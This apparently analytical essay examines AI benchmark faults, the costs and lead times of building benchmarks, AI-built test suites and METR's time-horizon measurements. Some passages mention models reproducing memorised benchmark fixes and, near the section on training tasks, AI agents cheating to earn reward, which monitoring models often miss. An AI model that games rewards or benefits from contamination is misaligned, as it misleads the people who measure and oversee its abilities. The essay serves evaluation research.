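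OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that models found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty and the ceiling is 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which would leave about three points of headroom instead of the apparent 19.

Models can exceed this ceiling if they have memorized answers from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description left out. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had added this parameter. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all of these models reproduced some of the original fixes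 or descriptions. This contamination raises g in the earlier formula. A score well above 84% would suggest that a model had been trained on the tasks.

OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting a benchmark on which an Anthropic model held the record, but it published detailed examples that others can check. Less than five months later, it also criticised the replacement it had recommended, SWE-bench Pro, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of its tasks were broken. This time, AI agents did part of the review under human supervision, and human annotators did a separate round.

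### Why rankings changed so little

A faulty problem that every model fails doesn't affect which model comes first. For ranking, the original Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath worked like a test with 172 sound problems instead of 300. Random error is about a third larger on the shorter test, relative to the gaps between models, so close rivals are harder to separate, but a model with a clear lead still ranks first.

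Rankings can change if faults affect some models more than others. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, warns that faulty questions can promote weak models and penalise better ones. This could happen if one model had memorised the benchmark's wrong answers and another answered correctly. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites an audit of benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, in which corrections changed the ranking of methods. FrontierMath's stable order is reassuring for that benchmark, but others need their own checks.

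The result supports Burnham and Adamczewski to the extent that they want benchmarks for comparing models, but it is a problem for anyone who needs an upper bound on a model's ability. GPT-5.5's original score on Tier 4 implied that the model failed nearly two-thirds of such problems, when it could solve almost three-quarters. A similar fault in a test of dangerous biology could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

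### What a proper check costs

The SWE-bench Verified audit required at least 828 reviews. That comes to 414 hours and about $25,000, or $300 for each faulty task found, at the half hour per review and $60 an hour assumed earlier for the original screening. Builders who want to avoid such repairs must spend more before release. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor reports that tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, averaged three hours of human review each. At $100 an hour, reviewing one task would cost $300, more than the estimated $223 that GPQA's builders spent on each question.

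Checking research mathematics costs even more. If a specialist needs eight hours to check a FrontierMath problem and charges $100 an hour, checking all 350 would cost $280,000, more than the low estimate for building Tiers 1–3. The work would take 2,800 hours, or 14 weeks for 20 mathematicians who can each spare ten hours a week. Checking every problem before release would therefore delay the benchmark by about as long as any recent model has stayed in the lead.

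AI can reduce this work by flagging problems for specialists to check first. Checking only the third of the problems flagged in May would have cut the bill to about $93,000, but missed at least 30 faulty problems. AI reviewers also seem to be improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors AI models could detect in policy research papers. The best detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months, and the lowest price for detecting half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Benchmark questions may be harder to check than these papers, and a high detection rate doesn't rule out false alarms that waste experts' time.

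Checking benchmarks already in use also costs money. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no ranking of coding models should appear without a public record of audits and contamination checks. The record would also include a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks, so that readers could see how much the faulty ones changed the result.

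AI models may become good reviewers too late to extend a benchmark's useful life. Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath 19 months after the original, when Fable 5 could already solve 88% of Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra finished the tier three months later. Models might help earlier if problem writers supply full written solutions, as Humanity's Last Exam required, because a model may be able to spot a mistake in a solution it couldn't have produced. If models can't follow the solution, only human specialists can tell whether the answer key is right.

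## Whether building can be made faster, and how much AI can do of it

Careful checking makes a benchmark take longer to build, and builders have little time to spare because the next model may saturate the test. They announce release dates but seldom say when they started. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception. Its organisers called for questions in mid-September 2024, stopped taking entries for the prizes on 1 November and released the exam in late January 2025. Contributors had about seven weeks to write questions, and the organisers then needed another twelve to finish the reviews, choose the final questions and test models on them.

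| Benchmark | Period | Length | What the start date marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, original version | Until November 2024 | About 7 months | Outside estimate from job advertisements |
| Humanity's Last Exam | September 2024 to January 2025 | About 4 months | Call for questions |
| First Proof, third batch | August to October 2026 | Under 3 months | First submissions |
| FrontierMath Erdős | August to 1 September 2026 | About a month | Choice from a list of open problems |

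The two shortest projects used problems that mathematicians had already posed or solved for their own purposes. All four figures leave out the time it took to come up with the idea and get funding.

### What more people can speed up

A thousand contributors can write questions at once, and most reviewing can be divided the same way. But someone has to decide what the benchmark measures before the writing starts, and the final check for gaps and duplicates has to wait for the whole set. Recruitment can also cause delays. With GDPval, OpenAI could identify good reviewers only after seeing their work.

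Suppose a benchmark takes 24 weeks to build. The next table shows how that time changes if the builders triple the number of writers and reviewers, and then if they also use AI to halve the time needed for software.

| Stage | Weeks at first | Three times the writers and reviewers | AI also halves the software work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and trial | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Software | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Writing questions | 8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
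| Reviewing questions | 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Final review and release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 13 |

If builders make a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Writing and reviewing take half of the 24 weeks, so p is 0.5 and s is 3, which gives 1.5. Hiring still more people helps less and less. Even if writing and reviewing took no time at all, the other stages would still take 12 weeks, and the project would be only twice as fast.

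Some of the software work can be done in parallel, though. Adamczewski, who did most of the engineering for MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that having three engineers would have sped it up a lot, but was less sure that a team of 20 would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100.

When AI builds a benchmark, some steps still have to happen one after another. In one experiment, an agent revised its benchmark ten times, basing each revision on how models had done on the previous version. Each model had up to 24 hours per task, so the test runs alone could take ten days, however many computers the builders had.

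### How Epoch AI uses AI

Adamczewski guesses that AI doubles the speed of benchmark building, but the effect on lead time depends on which stages it speeds up. If it speeds up every stage, the 24-week project takes 12 weeks. If it speeds up only software, which takes a quarter of the time (p = 0.25), the project takes 21 weeks.

AI helped Epoch AI least in choosing what to test. Burnham was disappointed by AI's ideas for Open Problems. Adamczewski found that models were bad at picking programs for MirrorCode, but their broad knowledge of software made it worth having them produce long lists to choose from. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made better suggestions than earlier models.

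Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for a benchmark of chess puzzles, while Burnham reviewed the resulting puzzles, pointed out problems and asked for changes. Burnham expects that researchers will next set up the framework and have AI propose ten or a hundred tasks, most of them worth checking. Burnham guessed it would be six months to three years, probably closer to three, before someone could simply ask an AI for a benchmark in a given field.

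### Benchmarks on request

AI can already build benchmarks in a limited sense. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a system that starts from a request such as testing whether a model can follow one speaker while others talk. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol divide the request into smaller skills, search for existing labelled data, and write and review the questions. In one case, the system took a photo labelled "German Shepherd", looked up what the breed does when herding sheep, and wrote a question about how to reassign the dog's duties. Xiong and colleagues used BenchHarness to build 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, covering text, images and sound.

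Similar systems exist for other kinds of work. With Bouzenia and Pradel's *BenchMeUp* (2026), a researcher describes a software engineering task, where to find examples and what counts as a correct result. Agents then build the tasks and test each one in a fresh environment. *HARDEN* (2026) searches for harder versions of existing questions. It warns that an edit, such as changing the financial year in a question about a company's accounts, may lower models' scores but also change the correct answer. *EvalBuilder* (2026) has an agent write a small benchmark that should rank models in the same order as an expensive one. This could save on running costs, but somebody must first build the expensive benchmark and test models on it.

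Building a benchmark with AI takes little machine time. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system for testing AI that perceives and acts in physical or simulated spaces, took 86 minutes on average to build a set of 10,000 questions. It took an hour and a half to build and validate 20 tasks that a model has to carry out in a simulation. In the 24-week example, cutting the writing time to almost nothing would save eight weeks, as much as tripling the number of writers and reviewers did. Further savings would have to come from the other stages, of which checking is the hardest to hand over to AI.

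### Can a model check what a model wrote?

Human reviewers found 98.2% of BenchHarness answers correct, a much higher rate than auditors found in FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. But the questions were easier, and many drew on data that people had already labelled. The reviewers also had help from GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that wrote the questions.

A model's agreement with an answer key that another model wrote is weak evidence that the key is right. In a geography benchmark, the reviewers judged seven of the key's 200 answers wrong, but the published scores show that GPT-6.1 Sol lost points on only three items, so it must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least four. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that had no part in writing the questions, got the same score, so it must also have matched at least four of the wrong answers.

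When the answer is a computer program, the answer key is usually a set of tests, and models can be bad at writing them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to write tests from short descriptions of programming tasks. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, although the same models were fairly good at judging whether a given program was correct. The models chose useful inputs but often gave the wrong expected output or added requirements missing from the description. OpenAI found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests written by human programmers.

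Reviewers are likely to miss such faults. In a related experiment with lists of acceptable answers, models detected a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. Reviewers can see a wrong entry on the page, but they have to think of a missing answer themselves.

Chen and colleagues partly fixed the problem by discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. The remaining tests rejected at most 5% of correct programs, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. Running a correct program to get the expected outputs made many of the other sets usable. Both methods require a correct solution to begin with. In the main experiments, models wrote their tests in a single pass, without reasoning first. Reasoning helped one Claude Opus model considerably but did not help GPT-5.1, so newer models may do better but won't necessarily.

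Expert checks are more encouraging in some areas. Two experts reviewed tasks and marking criteria for *SkillForgeBench* (2026), an automatically built test of AI agents. They gave high average ratings, and 95.9% of their paired ratings were within a point of each other, though this is a loose standard of agreement when most ratings are high. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) says that tests of research reports are professional and reliable when people write them or builders adapt expert material, but that both take a lot of human work.

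### Harder than the experts' questions, but not for long

AI-written tests can be harder than the human-written tests they are based on. In *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote 50 data analysis tasks in each of three scientific fields. For each task, the model chose a topic, a type of data and a kind of analysis, planned the question and files, and then tried to solve the task several times. If the task was too easy or its answer unclear, the model revised the plan, for up to ten rounds in all.

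In computational biology, ten models averaged 79.8% on a benchmark written by people, 57.4% on tasks written by Opus 4.8 and 74.1% on tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In materials science, the corresponding averages were 95.7%, 70.2% and 77.6%. The next table shows how four of the models did on the AI-written tasks across all three fields.

| Model tested | Tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
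|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8% | 94.0% |

Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 15 points on the tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote, but leads by three on the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. Each model had revised its tasks to make them harder for itself, so its own set probably targets its particular weaknesses. A model that is being ranked should therefore not write the whole test.

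The tasks also did not stay difficult for long. Opus 5 scored 19.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote, and GPT-6 Astra scored 15.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. By the 80% yardstick, both sets were already saturated in the paper that introduced them. BenchHarness's benchmarks were also too easy for strong models. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 95% on the seven image benchmarks, and about 2% of the reference answers were wrong, so there was almost no room for higher scores. The benchmarks were still useful for comparing weaker models, since eight of the nine freely downloadable models averaged below 65%.

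There is little evidence about longer periods. Akhtar and colleagues found low saturation among fully machine-generated benchmarks but considered them too recent to support conclusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that builders could replace an AI-written test whenever a new generation of models is released. This would keep some headroom, but scores from successive versions would not be directly comparable.

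Low scores can also come from bad questions. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had models write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Among the main models, the share of unusable questions ranged from 3.5% to 14.1%. When models wrote more unusable questions, their remaining questions also tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Models that were better at answering questions were only somewhat better at writing them (a rank correlation of 0.37). Both figures are rough because they come from so few models, but they suggest that the top-ranked model may not write the best test.

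Kim and colleagues checked the quality of their tasks, and the AI-written ones got higher average ratings than the human ones, but the raters were the two models that had written them. Even these models rated the AI-written tasks in materials science lower than the human benchmark for how easily the answers could be verified, at 3.49 and 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.76.

### One sentence or a detailed plan

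In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much human direction helps AI build benchmarks. They asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build ten-task benchmarks for AI research agents. When Muse Spark worked alone and chose its own subject, Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the resulting benchmark.

In a second benchmark, the model tested had to decide whether a scientific paper's authors had answered a reviewer's objection. Opus 5 scored 83.1% when a person had given Muse Spark a one-sentence aim, and 65.9% when a person had written a detailed plan and selected the source material. In a third benchmark, which tested whether models avoid research ideas that have already failed, the corresponding scores were 90.7% and 84.4%.

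People could also help after a run had started. Muse Spark stopped making progress while building a benchmark about programming errors that silently harm model training. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two copies, one of which received three instructions from a person: use jobs that last several hours, include complete files rather than excerpts, and grade how the repaired program behaves. Muse Spark's own score fell to 64.2% in that copy, compared with 88.1% in the other.

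These experiments were small, with only ten tasks per benchmark, and the autonomous result comes from a single run. The detailed plan also came with better source material, so it's unclear how much each helped. Li and colleagues kept the version on which Muse Spark did worst, which partly selects for bad luck. But luck can't explain the whole effect, because models that played no part in the building also scored much lower on the versions with detailed direction.

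The experiments fit Burnham's complaint about taste. An agent can now build a whole benchmark, but a few decisions by a person determine whether it is hard enough to be useful. Those decisions may not take long, but the agent can't continue until someone makes them. A stronger model than Muse Spark 1.1 might need less help, and Li and colleagues expect the need for direction to change as models improve.

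### How a model can set a task it can't solve

A model can write a task it can't solve if it has another way to know the answer. One way is to start with the answer and hide it. *RLVE* (2025) gives the example of a Sudoku program that fills in a complete grid, blanks out some squares, and later checks a solution against the rules, without ever having to solve the puzzle.

Kim and colleagues give a more realistic case from genetics. Laboratories attach a short barcode to each molecule so they can count molecules by counting barcodes. The first version of the task had error-free barcodes and was easy. The model building the task then added errors like those sequencing machines make, so that one molecule could appear under several slightly different barcodes. The solver was not told which barcodes had been changed, and in all three attempts it counted the altered barcodes as extra molecules.

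The hidden answer can also come from people. Li and colleagues took objections and replies from published peer reviews, which often record what the reviewer thought of the authors' reply. Muse Spark used that record to write the answer key, yet scored only 43.5% on the finished test. This method uses expert judgement efficiently, but it depends on experts continuing to leave such records.

If answers are easy to check, the benchmark builder doesn't need to know the answer in advance, as with the Hadamard matrix problem. MirrorCode gets its answer key from an existing program.

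Another way to make a task harder is to join many steps together. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a chain of 20 steps in only 36% of attempts. A builder that checks each step with a program before going on to the next can still produce a reliable answer key. The test measures how well the model avoids and catches mistakes over a long task, but it may not require any knowledge or idea that the builder lacked.

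None of these methods works if finding the answer requires solving the problem and solutions are hard to check. A model that can't work out how an unfamiliar protein behaves can't write a reliable answer key for a question about it, and an experiment to find out might take months. Open-ended advice, such as a plan for a new research programme, is just as difficult. Many of the dangerous abilities that safety testers worry about present the same problem.

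Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a compromise for subjects in which a person can recognise a specific mistake without following the whole solution. Eight models each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models looked for errors, and a question was rejected if any of them could show that it was unclear or its answer was wrong. Models acting as judges settled disputes when they were unanimous. People with advanced degrees decided the rest and had to rule only on the alleged error.

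People spent about 90 hours on the 352 questions, or 15 minutes per question. At $100 an hour, plus $3,300 to run the models, the total cost is about $12,300, or $35 per question, compared with an estimated $223 for GPQA. The $35 includes testing the eight models as well as writing the questions, but it isn't adjusted for questions that dropped out.

Some evidence suggests that people could keep judging such disputes as models improve. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight models, the ranking hardly changed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) likewise found that models were better at checking the steps of difficult mathematical solutions than at producing correct steps themselves.

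With this method, an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, especially if all the critics share a blind spot. A model also can't use a question that it answers badly, because its own answer must survive criticism. The test may be too hard for the other models, but it can't be much harder than what the best question writer can answer.

### Models that write their own training tasks

Some developers use the same techniques to let models create tasks for their own training. Li and colleagues describe three examples: self-challenging agents, which explore a set of software tools and write tasks with solutions and checking programs; SPICE, which bases its tasks on documents to keep them factual; and SPADE, which also trains the task writer so that the tasks change as the model improves. People no longer have to write each task, but they still choose the tools, the documents and the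 verifier, which decides what earns a reward. Human judgement therefore goes largely into the verifier, and a mistake there can do more harm than one in a benchmark because the model learns from it. Chen and colleagues found that training on answer keys written by a model, instead of complete ones, lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on a task with exactly defined answers and by 18.5 points on a vocabulary task, measured against a dictionary that itself leaves out some valid answers. Models also do not reliably notice when another model earns its reward by cheating. Li and colleagues gave eight models 169 records of AI research work that contained such cheating and asked them to find the exact commands responsible. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false accusations.

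## A worked calculation: human baselines for ever longer tasks

AI can write much of a benchmark, but it can't shorten the time a person needs to do a long task alone. METR has to know that time because it measures a task's difficulty in hours of human work. Its suite is a good case for calculating whether benchmark builders can keep pace with models, because the growth in what models can do and the work of testing people are both measured in those hours.

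### From success rates to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person takes 20 hours and another takes 45, the length is √(20 × 45) = 30 hours. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, a researcher usually estimates one, sometimes with an expert's help.

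A model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% for any β. The table gives the predictions for two invented models with β at 0.6.

| Task length | Model with a 12-hour horizon | Model with a 60-hour horizon |
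|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 72% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 60% |
| 120 hours | 20% | 40% |

The two models score almost the same on one-minute tasks and very differently on 30-hour ones. But they would be hard to tell apart with only ten 30-hour tasks, because chance alone typically moves a score on ten tasks by about 15 points.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model can replace 12 hours of serial human labour with a 50% success rate, according to a January note by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026). The model itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The 12 hours are the time a newcomer would need, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knew it well would probably be faster.

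### Out of hard tasks in three weeks

In late January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 20 February, it added the 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval started at 5.3 hours, and Planned Obsolescence puts its upper end at 66 hours rather than 60. The METR researcher who warned about upper bounds counted about a dozen tasks that the best models could not reliably do.

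With so few hard tasks left, adding or removing a single task might have changed the result from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20, according to METR's Joel Becker, quoted in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The 14.5-hour figure predates March, when METR corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR (2026) published a detailed check of its methods that month. When it left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts and its predecessor in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of work.

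The fitted curve can behave strangely at the edge of a suite. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved. Removing the occasional failures on very easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. The suite's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so its results became unreliable once models' horizons reached roughly half that length.

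### The November update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds some tasks that are estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended.

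Progress on tasks with checkable answers has continued at about the same pace. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. The increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is a doubling every four months, although the two results come from different sets of tasks. In January, the METR staff member who writes Planned Obsolescence expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave it about a one in five chance of passing 40.

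Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its employees considered none of the designs useful. This suggests that METR can't yet hand the design of its next suite to models, even though agents can now build simpler benchmarks on request.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would not affect the doubling time because it multiplies early and late horizons equally. Accounting for people's failed attempts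 raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could also change the doubling time.

Some doublings of task length can also be harder for a model than others, even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time humans needed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Among tasks of hundreds of hours, difficulty could level off again, which would make horizons jump, or rise more steeply, which would slow their growth.

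METR's hours may also correspond to far fewer hours of ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work at two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam had to convert other benchmark scores into METR's units and some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a program can check them, whereas real work often involves unclear requests and results that are hard to score. The calculation below covers only tasks of METR's kind, and realistic ones would be even harder to build.

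### A million dollars for 32-hour tasks

In spring 2026, the METR researcher worked out what it would take to extend the suite with 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on every task:

50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

The researcher expected this to cost more than a million dollars, or over $312 for each of the 3,200 hours, not including the work of writing the tasks. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, and at that rate the hours would cost $160,000. The researcher doesn't itemise the difference, but specialists earn more than the minimum, and METR also has to pay for recruitment and failed attempts. If half of all attempts failed and took as long as the successful ones, METR would have to pay for 6,400 hours to get 3,200 successful ones. At $150 an hour, that would cost $960,000, so a total of a million dollars is plausible.

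The length of the tasks was a bigger problem than the price. A team that had started in April and finished in October would have released a set of 32-hour tasks when the best models already had a horizon of about 40 hours, so those models would have passed more than half of the tasks at release.

### How long must the next tasks be?

Suppose the best model's horizon is now h hours and doubles every d months. A builder needs T months to make a benchmark, its lead time, and wants it to have a useful life of L months. At the end of that life, the best model's horizon will be

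h × 2^((T + L)/d)

and the benchmark needs tasks of at least that length. Builders who replace a benchmark every L months, and who need T months for each, will have about T/L projects under way at once.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The horizon today is 40 hours, the working week that Faisal reports.
- It keeps doubling at a constant rate. The main value of d is 3.6 months. The slower alternative is the six months that *BRIDGE* (2026) found with a different method, and three months stands for slightly faster progress.
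- The benchmark works until the best model's horizon equals the length of its longest tasks.
- It has 50 tasks of that length. Two people complete each one, and an hour of their time costs $312.50 with everything included, as in the METR researcher's estimate.
- Each person works on the task for 40 hours a week without a break, and all of them work at the same time.

| T (months) | L (months) | d (months) | Task length (hours) | Weeks for one person | Cost of baselines | Projects at once (T/L) |
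|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 226 | 6 | $7 million | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 403 | 10 | $13 million | 1 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.6 | 1,280 | 32 | $40 million | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.6 | 1,280 | 32 | $40 million | 0.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.6 | 4,064 | 102 | $127 million | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 640 | 16 | $20 million | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 160 | 4 | $5 million | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 640 | 16 | $20 million | 1 |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a benchmark that takes six months to build and lasts six months needs tasks of about 400 hours. Its replacement, due six months later, needs tasks of 1,280 hours, and the one after that needs 4,064. The cost of the baselines rises from $13 million to $40 million and then to $127 million. A leading AI company could still afford this, but METR or a university would probably need a very large donor by the second round.

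Building faster saves money because the tasks can be shorter. When T falls from 12 months to 6 and L stays at 6, task length and baseline cost both fall by more than two-thirds. The doubling time, d, matters more over longer periods. With a year to build and a year of use, the tasks must take 4,064 hours if d is 3.6 months, but 640 hours if d is 6 months.

Two of the plans in the table are impossible on any budget. A team that has six months to build a benchmark and wants it to last a year needs tasks that take one person 32 weeks, but it has only 26 weeks. If the team has a year to build it instead, the tasks need to take one person 102 weeks, and the team has only 52.

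The third assumption is also generous. METR's suite became unreliable when models' horizons reached about half the length of its longest tasks. If that holds for longer suites, builders would need to double every task length and every cost in the table. Testers who want to show that a model can't do something need this margin most, because they have to see the model fail.

### Twenty-five weeks at one desk

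A 1,000-hour task takes one person 25 working weeks, or nearly six months. A well-funded benchmark builder can hire a hundred people to work on fifty such tasks at once, but each person still needs 25 weeks. A specialist who can spare only ten hours a week would need almost two years. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks of even a few weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs.

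If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a builder's starting date matters a great deal. The table assumes that a 1,000-hour task is ready to hand to someone on that date.

| Starting date | Best model's horizon then | Models reach 1,000 hours after | Person finishes after | Useful life left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 hours | 16.7 months | 5.8 months | 10.9 months |
| In six months | 127 hours | 10.7 months | 5.8 months | 4.9 months |
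| In a year | 403 hours | 4.7 months | 5.8 months | None |

On these assumptions, if a builder waits a year to start, models would reach a task of any length before a person could finish it. A 600-hour task would take a person three and a half months, but models would reach it in two. A 2,000-hour task would take a person eleven and a half months, and models would reach it in a little over eight. The last useful starting date for any length is about eleven months from now, when the horizon passes roughly 330 hours. If the doubling time is six months, that date is nearly two years away.

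This happens because a person adds hours at a constant rate while the horizon grows exponentially. Someone who works full time puts in about 173 hours a month. Around March 2028, the horizon would reach 900 hours and be growing by 173 hours a month. After that, it would grow by more than an hour for every hour the person worked.

The dates depend on the trend continuing, and nobody has measured whether it holds for tasks this long. The calculation also leaves out some likely delays. People sometimes fail at long tasks, and METR counts only the times of successful attempts. If each of the two people attempting a task had an even chance of success, both would fail on about a quarter of the tasks. Out of 50 tasks, 12 or 13 would have no measured time after six months of work, and the builder would have to repeat those or estimate how long they take.

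### Estimating the hours

Estimating task lengths removes almost all of the wait, and METR already does this for some tasks. In its March analysis, METR compared its estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single person's measured time. So a task estimated at 1,000 hours could easily take 250 hours or 4,000. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of four equals about seven months of progress.

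Random errors would mostly cancel out across 50 tasks, but a shared bias would not. METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished, none of which took more than about 30 hours. Suppose that estimators are right about 10-hour tasks but give twice the true length for 1,000-hour ones. Horizons that seem to double every 3.6 months would actually be doubling every 4.2 months. If the estimates were instead off by the same percentage at every task length, the measured doubling time would still be correct.

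Even without any mistake in judgement, the longest estimates of task length are more likely than others to be too high, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky. METR thinks correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

*BRIDGE* estimates human times without asking anyone. It measures how difficult tasks are for a range of models, relates that difficulty to human time on tasks where the time is known, and uses the relationship to infer human times for other benchmarks. This costs very little, but it works worst on tasks that every model fails, which are the ones builders most need it for. Those failures show that a task is hard, but not whether a person would need 100 hours or 1,000. The method also assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the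 logarithm of human time, and Fithian's flat stretch is evidence that the relationship may not always be straight.

A language model can also estimate how long people would take, as in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used this method for a set of machine learning tasks. Those estimates were for a hypothetical median AI researcher with no AI help, while METR had let real people use AI on some of its research tasks. The two sets of horizons are therefore not directly comparable, even though both are in hours.

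A benchmark builder who only wants to rank models doesn't need to time people on the tasks. Nobody has timed a person on MirrorCode's programs, for example. Forecasters would lose the most from the lack of human times, because they can't convert a MirrorCode score into a length of human work to extrapolate.

### Sharing a task among several people

A team could finish a 1,000-hour task sooner than one person, but only as far as the work can be split. Suppose 400 hours must be done in order and five people share the other 600 equally. If they lost no time on coordination, they would finish in 520 hours, or 13 weeks, which is about half the time one person would need. Adding more people could never bring the total below ten weeks.

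The length of the task also becomes unclear. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time. By the same reasoning, a task that five people can finish in 520 hours should perhaps count as 520 hours, or as 400 if the team could be any size. AI agents can work in teams too, so the divisible part may be easy for them. Teams save the least time on the tasks that best fit METR's definition, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

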